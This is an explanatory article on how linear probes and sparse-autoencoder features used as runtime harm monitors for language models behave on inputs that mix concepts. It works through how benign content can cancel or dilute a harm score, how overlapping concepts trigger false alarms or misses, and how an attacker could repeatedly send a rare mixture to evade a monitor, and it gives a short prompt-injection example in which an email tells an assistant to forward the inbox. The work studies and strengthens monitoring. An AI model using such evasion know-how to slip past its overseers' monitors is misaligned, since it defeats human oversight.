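# How interpretability features and probes behave on inputs that mix concepts

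## What does it mean to validate a feature or probe on separate classes?

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers called the token's activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent, and their work can be used for monitoring. If a pattern in the activations goes along with harmful requests, a small program can check for it while the model is answering. The check takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. A runtime monitor is a detector that scores inputs or outputs while a deployed model is in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed such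 detectors against misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

Anyone who wants to rely on a feature or probe first has to show that it detects the concept it is named for. The usual test is to take two clearly distinct sets of inputs, such as plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, and check that the feature or probe scores the first set higher. Real inputs often mix the two. How far success on the separate sets carries over to mixed inputs depends a good deal on how researchers build the detector and define success.

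### A probe for harmful requests

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives a complete method for building a probe that detects harmful requests. Schwarz adapted the method from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026).

Schwarz began with 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful, and 100 from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. The two sets that a probe learns to separate are called its training contrast. For each request, the model produced one activation vector per token at a given layer. Combining information across tokens to get one result per request is called pooling. Schwarz took the maximum of each vector component over all tokens. Other researchers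 take the mean, keep only the last token, or score every token and then pool the scores.

Schwarz then averaged the pooled vectors of the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction, a vector in activation space that points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. If *h* and *b* are the two averages and *z* is the pooled vector of a new request, the direction *v* and the score *s* are

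*v* = (*h* − *b*) / ‖*h* − *b*‖  and  *s* = *v* · *z*.

The second step projects the request onto the direction by multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the products. Suppose activations had only two components, and the average was *h* = (5, 2) for harmful requests and *b* = (2, 6) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, −0.8). The average harmful request then scores 1.4 and the average harmless one −3.6. A new request at (4, 3) scores 0, which is between the two averages.

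Subtracting averages is the simplest way to find a direction. Another common way is logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. Any probe that scores activations along a single direction is a linear probe.

Schwarz still had to choose a layer and a threshold, the score above which a monitor flags an input. Schwarz tried every layer on a fresh batch of 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests and kept the one that best ranked the harmful requests above the harmless ones. Schwarz then set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores in that batch, so that about 95% of harmful requests would score above it. This rule doesn't depend on the harmless scores, but it works well as long as they are all far below the harmful ones, as they are for a batch of Alpaca requests. Schwarz then applied the threshold unchanged to other datasets, which makes it a transferred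 threshold.

### Counting the errors

AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If three harmful requests score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

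A monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on one, so the AUROC here is 0.92 whichever threshold the monitor uses. With the threshold at 6, the monitor catches the harmful requests that scored 9 and 7 and misses the one that scored 4, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful inputs it misses, is 1/3. It flags no harmless requests, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 0. With the threshold at 3.5, it catches every harmful request but flags one in four harmless ones.

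A classifier can be good at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones and still miss most of the harmful ones at a threshold that keeps false alarms low. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, and measured an AUROC of 0.94. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 30% of the harmful ones. A service that handles a million harmless requests a day would still get 10,000 false alarms at that threshold. Llorente-Saguer therefore recommends reporting the detection rate at a low false positive rate beside every AUROC, and stating which harmless inputs were used.

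### Features from sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies the directions first and leaves the researcher to find out what they mean. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the network turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of numbers,

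*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W x* + *c*),

where *W* and *c* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds *x* by adding up the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its number in the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes most of the list to zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives typical sizes: tens of thousands of dictionary entries, of which some hundreds are active at once. Each entry is a feature. More loosely, researchers use "feature" for any direction or learned unit that they take to stand for one concept.

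An autoencoder's features are learned without labels, so someone has to name them afterwards, and this again involves comparing separate classes. To find features for particular languages, Deng and colleagues ran the same sentences through a model in ten languages. For each feature and language, they took the average activation on that language and subtracted the average on the other nine. They called the features with the largest differences "language-specific". For instance, one feature in the tenth layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B was strongly active on Chinese and hardly at all on anything else. This calculation is close to Schwarz's difference of averages and gives the same kind of evidence. Every text in the comparison was in a single language, as Deng and colleagues point out before they test mixed ones.

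### How the sets come to be so clean

A pure input is one that researchers choose because it clearly belongs to one class and lacks the other class's content. The easiest way to get pure inputs is to take the two classes from sources that have little in common. A standard pairing is AdvBench for harmful prompts and Alpaca for safe ones. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes probes for 55 kinds of harm, all using Alpaca prompts as the safe baseline. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined AdvBench and other harmful collections with Alpaca, a similar instruction set called Dolly, and two sets of factual questions. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on every combination when the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples.

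The other way to get separate classes is to filter out the examples in between. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message for each, keeping the two messages as similar as possible. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers used messages scored 1 to 3 as the low-stakes class and those scored 8 to 10 as the high-stakes class. They discarded messages scored 4 to 7, along with any on which GPT-4o reported low confidence. One discarded example describes journalists carefully checking claims about the local benefits of an organic farming scheme, which is neither trivial nor an emergency.

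McKenzie and colleagues applied the same filter to their evaluation data, which they drew from six outside datasets that included medical notes, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. (The paper gives the confidence cut-off as 8 in the main text but 6 in the appendix on evaluation data.) They then balanced each set to half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Their main result, a mean AUROC above 0.91, therefore covers only messages that GPT-4o classified clearly as high-stakes or low-stakes. The test contains no examples from the middle of the scale, though the result may well hold there too.

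*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested lie-detecting probes on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the evaluation kept only answers above 90 or below 10.

One good reason to validate on separate classes is that labels for borderline cases are poor, which makes tests on those cases unreliable. When McKenzie and colleagues had pairs of people rate samples from the evaluation sets, the two agreed on high or low stakes only 78% of the time, and 58% of the time on a set of prompts that often depended on cultural background. Had the researchers kept the borderline cases, some of the probe's apparent errors would have been errors in the labels. Separate classes also allow a controlled comparison. Deng and colleagues used sentences that were translations of one another, so language was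 nearly the only difference between the sets. Finally, the test rules out some bad probes, since a probe that cannot tell AdvBench from Alpaca will not manage harder cases.

### What a clean test leaves open

A request can use dangerous vocabulary, and it can ask for help with something harmful. Most AdvBench requests do both and most Alpaca requests do neither, so a probe that responds only to the vocabulary would get about the same AUROC on this pair of datasets as a probe that responds only to the harmful aim. Telling the two probes apart requires requests that have one property without the other, which pure sets exclude by design.

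A probe may even pick up a property that has nothing to do with meaning. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop while almost no Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of Wang and colleagues' dataset combinations. Even after McKenzie and colleagues removed messages full of giveaway words, a word-counting classifier sorted 88.9% of their training data correctly. These results don't prove that the probes rely on such cues, but they do mean that a high score on the clean sets can't show whether a probe relies on them. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, researchers in the field have long cautioned that a probe can be accurate without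 reading the property it is named for.

In earlier work on image models, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues learned directions for the same 32 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "chair", from two photo collections. The directions worked reasonably well on their own collections, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

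The choice of harmless examples matters as much as the choice of harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are, instead of a probe. On one Llama model, the detector separated AdvBench's harmful prompts well from ordinary chat requests, but its scores for the AdvBench prompts overlapped substantially with those for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

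Medicine calls this problem spectrum bias. It affects studies that test a diagnostic method on people already known to be ill and on a separate group of healthy volunteers. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it, so the method looks better than it is. Such studies leave out patients with mild cases or with other diseases that look similar. The scores that McKenzie and colleagues discarded correspond closely to the mild cases. Mixtures fit the comparison less well, because an input can contain two things at full strength and a rater may give it a 9 without hesitation. Dropping the middle of the scale therefore does not remove every mixture, and restoring it would not test them properly.

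### Four kinds of mixed input

A mixed input contains two or more of the concepts being told apart. Interference is a change in one concept's score caused by the presence of another. Different forms of mixture require different abilities from a detector.

Sometimes the concepts appear in separate passages of one prompt. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for precise instructions for harassing people in the street. A long, harmless report that ends with one harmful request is the same kind of mixture. Each passage contains only one concept, and the detector's output depends heavily on how it pools tokens.

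In other cases, the input can't be split into separate parts because a single request combines dangerous vocabulary with a legitimate aim. "How to kill a Python process" is a question about stopping a computer program. Wang and colleagues take it from XSTest, a collection that includes 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. In a more serious example from Schwarz, a security team analysing a malicious program after a break-in uses much of the same language as someone who wants to deploy it. To test for this, Schwarz assembled matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic and in similar wording.

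A third form arises when the model processes material written by someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The input then combines a legitimate task with an illegitimate injected instruction. A monitor could look for exposure, which means that injected text is present in the context of an agent (a model that can take actions such as sending mail), or for commitment, which means that the agent acts on that text. An agent can be exposed without committing if it reads the line and ignores it.

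The last form is code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one text or sentence. Users in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, commonly switch between languages. For example, the prompt "论文的introduction怎么写" asks in Chinese how to write the introduction of a paper but keeps the word "introduction" in English. Because neither language is harmful, code-switching is a convenient test of whether two features keep their meaning when both concepts are present.

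A varied training set doesn't necessarily contain mixed inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data, and McKenzie and colleagues generated messages in English, French, German and Hindi. Merging sources exposes a probe to more topics and styles, and it probably makes shortcuts such as the full stop in AdvBench less useful. But McKenzie and colleagues asked for one language per message, so a probe can be trained on all four languages without any sentence that contains two of them.

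## Why can a direction that separates pure classes misread a mixture?

A probe built from two pure classes, such as harmful and harmless text, measures where an input lies between them. Text that contains both kinds of content also lies between them, so it can get a middling score even though all of its harmful content is still there. An example with two vectors is enough to show this, and it can be extended to overlapping concepts and rescaled activations, which cause other errors.

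### Benign content can cancel the alarm

Suppose a model represents harmful content by adding a vector *h* to the activation, and benign content by adding a vector *b*. Both are unit vectors at right angles to each other, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Benign content means something present in the text, such as a travel itinerary, not just the absence of harm. The activation is then *h* for a purely harmful input, *b* for a purely benign one, and *h* + *b* for an input that contains both.

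A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average benign activation from the average harmful one, which gives *h* − *b*, or (1, −1). (Scaling this to length one would divide every score by about 1.4, so the example leaves that step out.) The scores are

harmful only: (*h* − *b*) · *h* = 1
benign only: (*h* − *b*) · *b* = −1
both: (*h* − *b*) · (*h* + *b*) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Harmful content (*h*) adds 1 to the score regardless of what else the input contains, but benign content (*b*) subtracts 1. If the benign content is twice as strong as the harmful content, the activation is *h* + 2*b* and the score is −1, the same as for *b* alone.

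Whether a monitor flags an input that scores 0 depends on its threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* describes a 2026 study's difference-of-means probes, which use a threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores. Here that midpoint is 0, the same as the mixture's score, so any small variation decides whether the monitor flags the mixture. Schwarz's rule sets the threshold at the low end of the harmful scores, which here is close to 1, so the monitor would miss the mixture. The probe makes no errors on pure inputs with either threshold.

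A more sophisticated fitting method doesn't help much if the training contrast stays the same. The direction with the widest gap between *h* and *b* is still *h* − *b*. Using the same training prompts, Llorente-Saguer compared the difference of averages with a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Across 12 models, the two directions were only about 9° apart on average.

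Balancing the training data helps. Suppose equal numbers of training inputs contain neither kind of content, only benign content, only harmful content, and both. The harmful class then averages *h* + *b*/2 and the harmless class *b*/2, so the difference is *h*.

| Content of the input | Activation | Score, pure training classes | Score, all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
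| Benign only | *b* | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful only | *h* | 1 | 1 |
| Both | *h* + *b* | 0 | 1 |

The probe trained on the pure classes doesn't separate inputs with both kinds of content from inputs with neither. The other probe separates harmful from harmless inputs in all four rows. Its direction has no component for benign content because benign content is equally common in its two classes.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in a language model. They computed steering directions, which change what a model writes when added to its activations. For ten concepts, they built one dataset with a natural spread of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic group. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the average activation over all the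 classes from the concept's average. With the skewed data, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% (0.849²) of its squared length lay along the topic direction. In the worked example, *b* makes up half the squared length of *h* − *b*.

The skew also made steering less effective. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, then rose to 0.583 when Xenos and colleagues removed the topic component by hand. They added the skew deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary datasets. But a contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca is also skewed, since they differ in topic and style as well as in harmfulness.

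### Overlapping concepts can add up to a false alarm

So far *h* and *b* have been at right angles. If they are not, even a probe that has learned exactly *h* will respond to benign content. For an activation that is a sum of concept directions *v*ᵢ of length one, each multiplied by a strength *a*ᵢ, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the score for concept *j* as

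*v*ⱼ · *x* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The first term is the strength of the concept itself. The rest is interference, and each concept contributes its own strength multiplied by its overlap with *v*ⱼ.

Suppose *h* has a cosine of 0.4 with each of several benign concepts, and the monitor flags scores above 0.7. A purely harmful input scores 1 and an input with one benign concept scores 0.4, so the monitor classifies both correctly. But an input with two of the benign concepts scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and sets off a false alarm. A researcher who tested the benign concepts one at a time would not find this error, because each scores well below the threshold on its own.

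Overlap can also be negative. If a benign concept's direction has a cosine of −0.4 with the harm direction, an input containing both harmful content and that concept scores 0.6, and the monitor misses it.

A cosine of 0.4 is plausible for related concepts. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" in an image classifier. Some of this overlap may come from the training examples, since sinks and toilets often appear in the same photographs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports a similar pattern in celebrity portraits, where "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together and have very similar directions.

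Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested how accurately a probe can detect a concept from such associations alone. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without a horse that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Over 148 concepts, these second probes were 74% accurate at detecting the original concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which suggests that much of what an ordinary probe detects is what usually appears alongside the concept.

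How much two directions overlap also depends on what the researcher subtracts to build them. *The Pain Axis* (2026) builds pain directions in language models by subtracting the average of control sentences, some of which express fear or negative emotion. One of these directions had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative emotion direction. When the researchers built all the directions against neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the concepts separately, because the subtraction may have removed what they share.

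If a researcher knows which benign concepts overlap with *h*, a probe can correct for them. Suppose there are two, *b*₁ and *b*₂, at right angles to each other. The direction *h* − 0.4*b*₁ − 0.4*b*₂ gives both of them a score of 0 and still gives *h* a score of 0.68, so a lower threshold separates harmful from harmless inputs again. The best direction for detecting harmful content therefore differs from *h*, the direction along which harmful content moves the activation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between a direction that separates two classes and the direction that leads from one to the other. The difference between class averages on balanced data is *h* itself, so it doesn't correct for the overlap. Logistic regression can find the corrected direction if its training data include the benign concepts both with and without harmful content.

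### Why some overlap is unavoidable

The correction works because the example has few concepts. To remove all interference, the probe's direction would have to be perpendicular to the direction of every other concept in the model, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Activations in the model Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, but the text it processes involves far more than 4,096 concepts.

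According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by representing more concepts than they have dimensions. This works if only a few of the concepts are active at once, but some of the directions have to overlap. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. If the three are spread evenly, each pair has a cosine of −0.5.

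In a space with thousands of dimensions, most overlaps between concept directions can be tiny. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. At that size, a score would reach a threshold of 0.7 only if about 45 concepts were present at full strength, all with positive overlap. If positive and negative overlaps were mixed at random, 300 concepts would typically shift the score by about 0.27. Related concepts, such as computer security and hacking, are a larger danger for a monitor because their directions are likely to overlap by much more than chance.

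### How often do two concepts occur together?

The cosine between two directions is the same whether the two concepts often occur together or never do. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure that takes account of how the features are used. They define the effective interference between two features as

*I* = *ρ* × *π* × *M*.

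Here the geometric overlap *ρ* is the cosine between the two directions. The joint frequency *π* is the share of inputs on which both features are active. The joint magnitude *M* is the product of the two features' strengths, averaged over those inputs.

If two features have an overlap of 0.3 and each is active at strength 2, their joint magnitude is 4, and their interaction on any input where both are active is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The effective interference is this interaction multiplied by how often the features occur together. If they occur together on one input in a thousand, it is 1.2 × 0.001 = 0.0012. If they occur together on one input in five, it is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, or 200 times as much, even though the directions and the interaction on each such input are the same.

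This helps explain how a detector can pass a test on separated inputs and then fail in use. In a test on pure inputs, the joint frequency of the two concepts is close to zero, so the effective interference is too, even if the overlap is 0.9. The test can still show that a benign concept raises the harm score when it appears alone, but not what happens when several concepts affect the score at once, which is more common once users send inputs that combine them.

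However, low average interference doesn't make any particular mixture safe. At a joint frequency of 0.001, the two features appear together in only one input in a thousand, but they interact fully on that input. Someone trying to get past a monitor can send such an input every time. Costa and Tolooshams note that frequent weak interactions and rare strong ones can have the same effective interference, so they report the three factors as well as their product.

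Effective interference contributes to the squared length of the activation that the features rebuild, so it differs from the error in a probe's score. If both features have strength 2, the projection formula gives a shift of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in each one's score, while the effective interference is 1.2. Each feature alone would contribute 2² = 4 to the squared length, and the pair contributes 4 + 4 + 2 × 1.2 = 10.4.

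Costa and Tolooshams call positive interference constructive and negative interference destructive, but they mean only that the two parts reinforce or partly cancel each other. They caution that the sign alone does not imply a benefit or a harm, either to the accuracy of the rebuilt activation or to the model's later behaviour. In the example of the monitor with the threshold of 0.7, a positive overlap of 0.4 causes the false alarm on two benign concepts, but it also raises a weakly harmful input from 0.5 to 0.9, so the monitor catches it. Positive and negative terms can also cancel in a total, so a small net value can hide large interactions. The interference measure describes features that an autoencoder has learned, which may not match the concepts the network uses.

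Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and tracked both quantities during training. In the most tightly constrained versions, overlap across the whole dictionary increased while effective interference fell from its peak. They attribute this to training pushing features apart mainly when they are active together. If they are right, features that rarely occurred together in the training data had little pressure to separate, and their overlap would show up on an unusual mixture. In less constrained versions, the network could use one vector to detect a feature and a different one to rebuild the activation. Features that often occurred together could then overlap in the rebuilding step without much effect on each other's detection. Using separate vectors makes the same kind of correction as subtracting 0.4*b*₁ and 0.4*b*₂ from *h*.

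### Scaling the activation to a fixed length

If a detector normalises activations (scales them all to the same length), adding another concept to a harmful input can remove most of its score, even if the concepts are all at right angles to each other. The added concept makes the activation longer, so normalising shrinks every part of it, including the part along *h*.

With *n* concepts of equal strength at right angles, one of them *h*, the activation has length √*n*. After it is divided by that length, the score along *h* is 1/√*n*. This is 1 for harmful content alone, 0.71 with one other concept, 0.58 with two and 0.45 with four. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would catch the harmful content alone or with one companion, and miss it with two or more. The amount of harmful content is the same throughout. (Averaging over the tokens of a long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage in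 a similar way, as a later section explains.)

Some harm detectors use normalised scores. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one that takes the cosine between a harm direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts scored near zero in the early layers and about 0.4 or more in the late ones, while benign prompts stayed near zero on average. A cosine of 0.4 means the harm direction accounts for 16% of the activation's squared length. If more unrelated content doubled the other 84%, the cosine would fall to about 0.29.

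Language models also normalise activations internally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that nearly all of the open models it analyses apply RMSNorm before each main component of a layer. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The result does not depend on the activation's original length, so a probe on the raw activation can pick up length differences that are absent from the next component's input.

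A network can even use the effect. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained models of about 4,000 parameters to infer a hidden cause from one or two observed symbols. They found that the models use the final normalisation step to count the observed variables.

There is also evidence that normalisation often matters little. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), probes recovered the grammatical links between words about equally well from raw and normalised activations. Their best scores were 0.7755 and 0.7741 respectively, and the average difference across layers was 0.005. However, each probe was trained on ordinary sentences in the same form, raw or normalised, that it was tested on. This is easier than applying a fixed threshold to an input with an unusual number of concepts.

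The 1/√*n* rule also fails if a few entries of the activation are much larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that such entries occur at certain tokens and largely determine the number that normalisation divides by. Suppose one of them contributes 100 to the squared length. The score along *h* is then 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995 for harmful content alone and 1/√105 ≈ 0.0976 with four other concepts. This is a fall of about 2%, compared with 55% in the simple example.

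### When concepts do not simply add

This arithmetic assumes that each concept adds its own fixed vector, whatever else is in the text. A successful probe doesn't show that. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three properties that researchers call linear: a flat boundary separates two classes, a change in one concept always moves the activation in the same direction, and the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for their combination. A test on pure classes checks only for the first property, but the example of *h* and *b* depends on the third.

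*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 blog post by Sam Marks, gives a reason to doubt that concepts always add fixed vectors to a model's activations. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about where cities are, half of which contained the word "not". A linear probe on Llama 2 13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of two conditions held, for instance that the text began with "Alice" or that it contained "not". This relation is called XOR, and no linear probe could detect it if the two conditions only added fixed vectors. Each vector alone would have to raise the probe's score above the threshold, so both together would raise it further, but the score needs to be below the threshold when both conditions hold. A commenter who tried a similar test on a different model got at most 75%, so the strength of the effect may vary.

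Another commenter's explanation is that a model computes each concept slightly differently when the other is present, because the two compete for the same parts of the network. The vector that harmful content adds would then change with its surroundings. The next section describes measurements of how closely the combined effect of several steering directions matches the sum of their separate effects.

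If concepts only add, a benign concept present in every training input cancels out of the difference and doesn't affect the probe. But Marks argues that if concepts interact, holding one constant can itself distort the probe. For example, let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation contains *t* × *g* + *t* × *q* × *p*, where *g* is a general truth direction and *p*, at right angles to it, is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns *g* + *p*. On a negated statement, its score is *t* × (‖*g*‖² − ‖*p*‖²). If *p* is longer than *g*, the probe scores every false negated statement above every true one.

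Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) observed something similar in Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but ranked true and false negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third. The general direction then became the larger of the two, and probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement. A detector may therefore misread a combination at one layer but read it correctly a few layers later.

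Training on all four combinations helps here too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses true and false versions of each fact, both affirmative and negated. In the notation above, the difference between true and false versions is proportional to *g* + *p* for affirmative statements and to *g* − *p* for negated ones. Adding these differences leaves only *g*, and subtracting them leaves only *p*.

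The example also assumes that there is a single direction *h* to find. Llorente-Saguer took activations from the same layer for the same kind of prompts and pooled them either by taking the maximum over the request's tokens or by using only the last token. The two resulting harm directions were about 73° apart, yet each had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations pooled the other way. An overlap of 0.4 between "harm" and some benign concept is therefore specific to the extraction method, and another pooling rule could give a different figure for the same model.

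## Do features found one at a time stay separate when several concepts are present?

The examples with *h* and *b* assume that each concept has its own direction and that the contributions of several concepts add up. Testing these assumptions requires inputs labelled for more than one concept, but most studies of features and probes look at one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labelled every sentence for four concepts and measured how the features for each concept behave alongside the others.

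### Sentences with four labels

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that builds English sentences from templates and word lists. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. By default the four labels vary independently, so a sentence about science is no more likely to be positive than any other sentence. Balanced training data like this gave the better probe in the example with *h* and *b*.

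The researchers then included more and more sentences in the training data that were both scientific and positive, raising the correlation between the two labels from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and finally 1.0. At 1.0 the two labels always occur together, so nothing in the training data could separate them. The labels were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that had learned a blend of science and positivity would do worse on those sentences.

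Mueller and colleagues used two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each label value, such as "past tense", they fitted a logistic regression probe on activations from the middle layer. They also trained four types of sparse autoencoder, including the ReLU type described earlier. A Top-K autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. SpADE compares an activation with its dictionary entries by distance, so it can capture concepts that no single flat boundary separates. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences instead of single activations.

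### Probes and features as detectors

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own label value and no better than chance on the other concepts, although every sentence contained all four kinds of information. For instance, a probe for the past tense did not help distinguish science from fantasy. Having several concepts in one sentence is therefore not in itself a problem for a linear probe, at least when its training data included them in all combinations.

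Mueller and colleagues compared probes with autoencoder features using the mean correlation coefficient. For each label value, they picked the feature whose activation correlated best with the label on the training data. They then measured that feature's correlation with the label on the test sentences and averaged the results over the concepts. A score of 1.0 would mean that each concept has one feature that tracks it perfectly.

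Probes did much better than autoencoders on this measure. Their scores stayed about the same until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, then fell, and at 0.9 the probes began to lose their lead. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the past tense and the passive voice as the correlated pair, the probes' scores also fell sharply at 0.9. The shift autoencoder started with a lower score but kept it even at a correlation of 1.0, as the theory behind it predicts.

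A tolerance for correlations up to 0.5 is more than enough for many datasets, but some standard contrasts have much higher correlations. Llorente-Saguer found that when AdvBench is paired with Alpaca, the final punctuation mark alone separates the two classes almost perfectly, so the correlation between harmfulness and punctuation is close to 1. Topic and style may correlate with harmfulness almost as strongly.

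Why did the autoencoders score lower, if the probes show that the information is there? Mueller and colleagues looked into this with four further measures:

- Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept needs only one feature.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which a classifier can recover a concept from all the features together.
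- Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier is enough to do so.

The autoencoders scored well on everything except completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. To find out how many, the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Performance levelled off at around ten features for most of the autoencoders, but kept improving up to 50 for the ReLU type.

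A monitor based on one "past tense" feature would therefore miss some of the tense information the autoencoder has extracted, even in simple sentences like these. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when the concepts to look for are known in advance.

### Steering one feature moves other concepts

A correlation between a feature and a concept doesn't show that the model uses the feature for that concept and nothing else. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered the models by setting the feature that correlated best with a concept to five times its highest value in the training data. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much each concept's log-odds changed (the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present). Because the autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, they added the missing part back so that any change came from the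 steering.

A feature's selectivity here is the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the total size of its effects on the other concepts. If steering the science feature has an effect of 2 on science and a total effect of 4 on the other concepts, its selectivity is 0.5. Selectivity exceeds 1 when a feature affects its own concept more than all the others combined.

Given how cleanly most features tracked one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected high selectivity. The averages were low:

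| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

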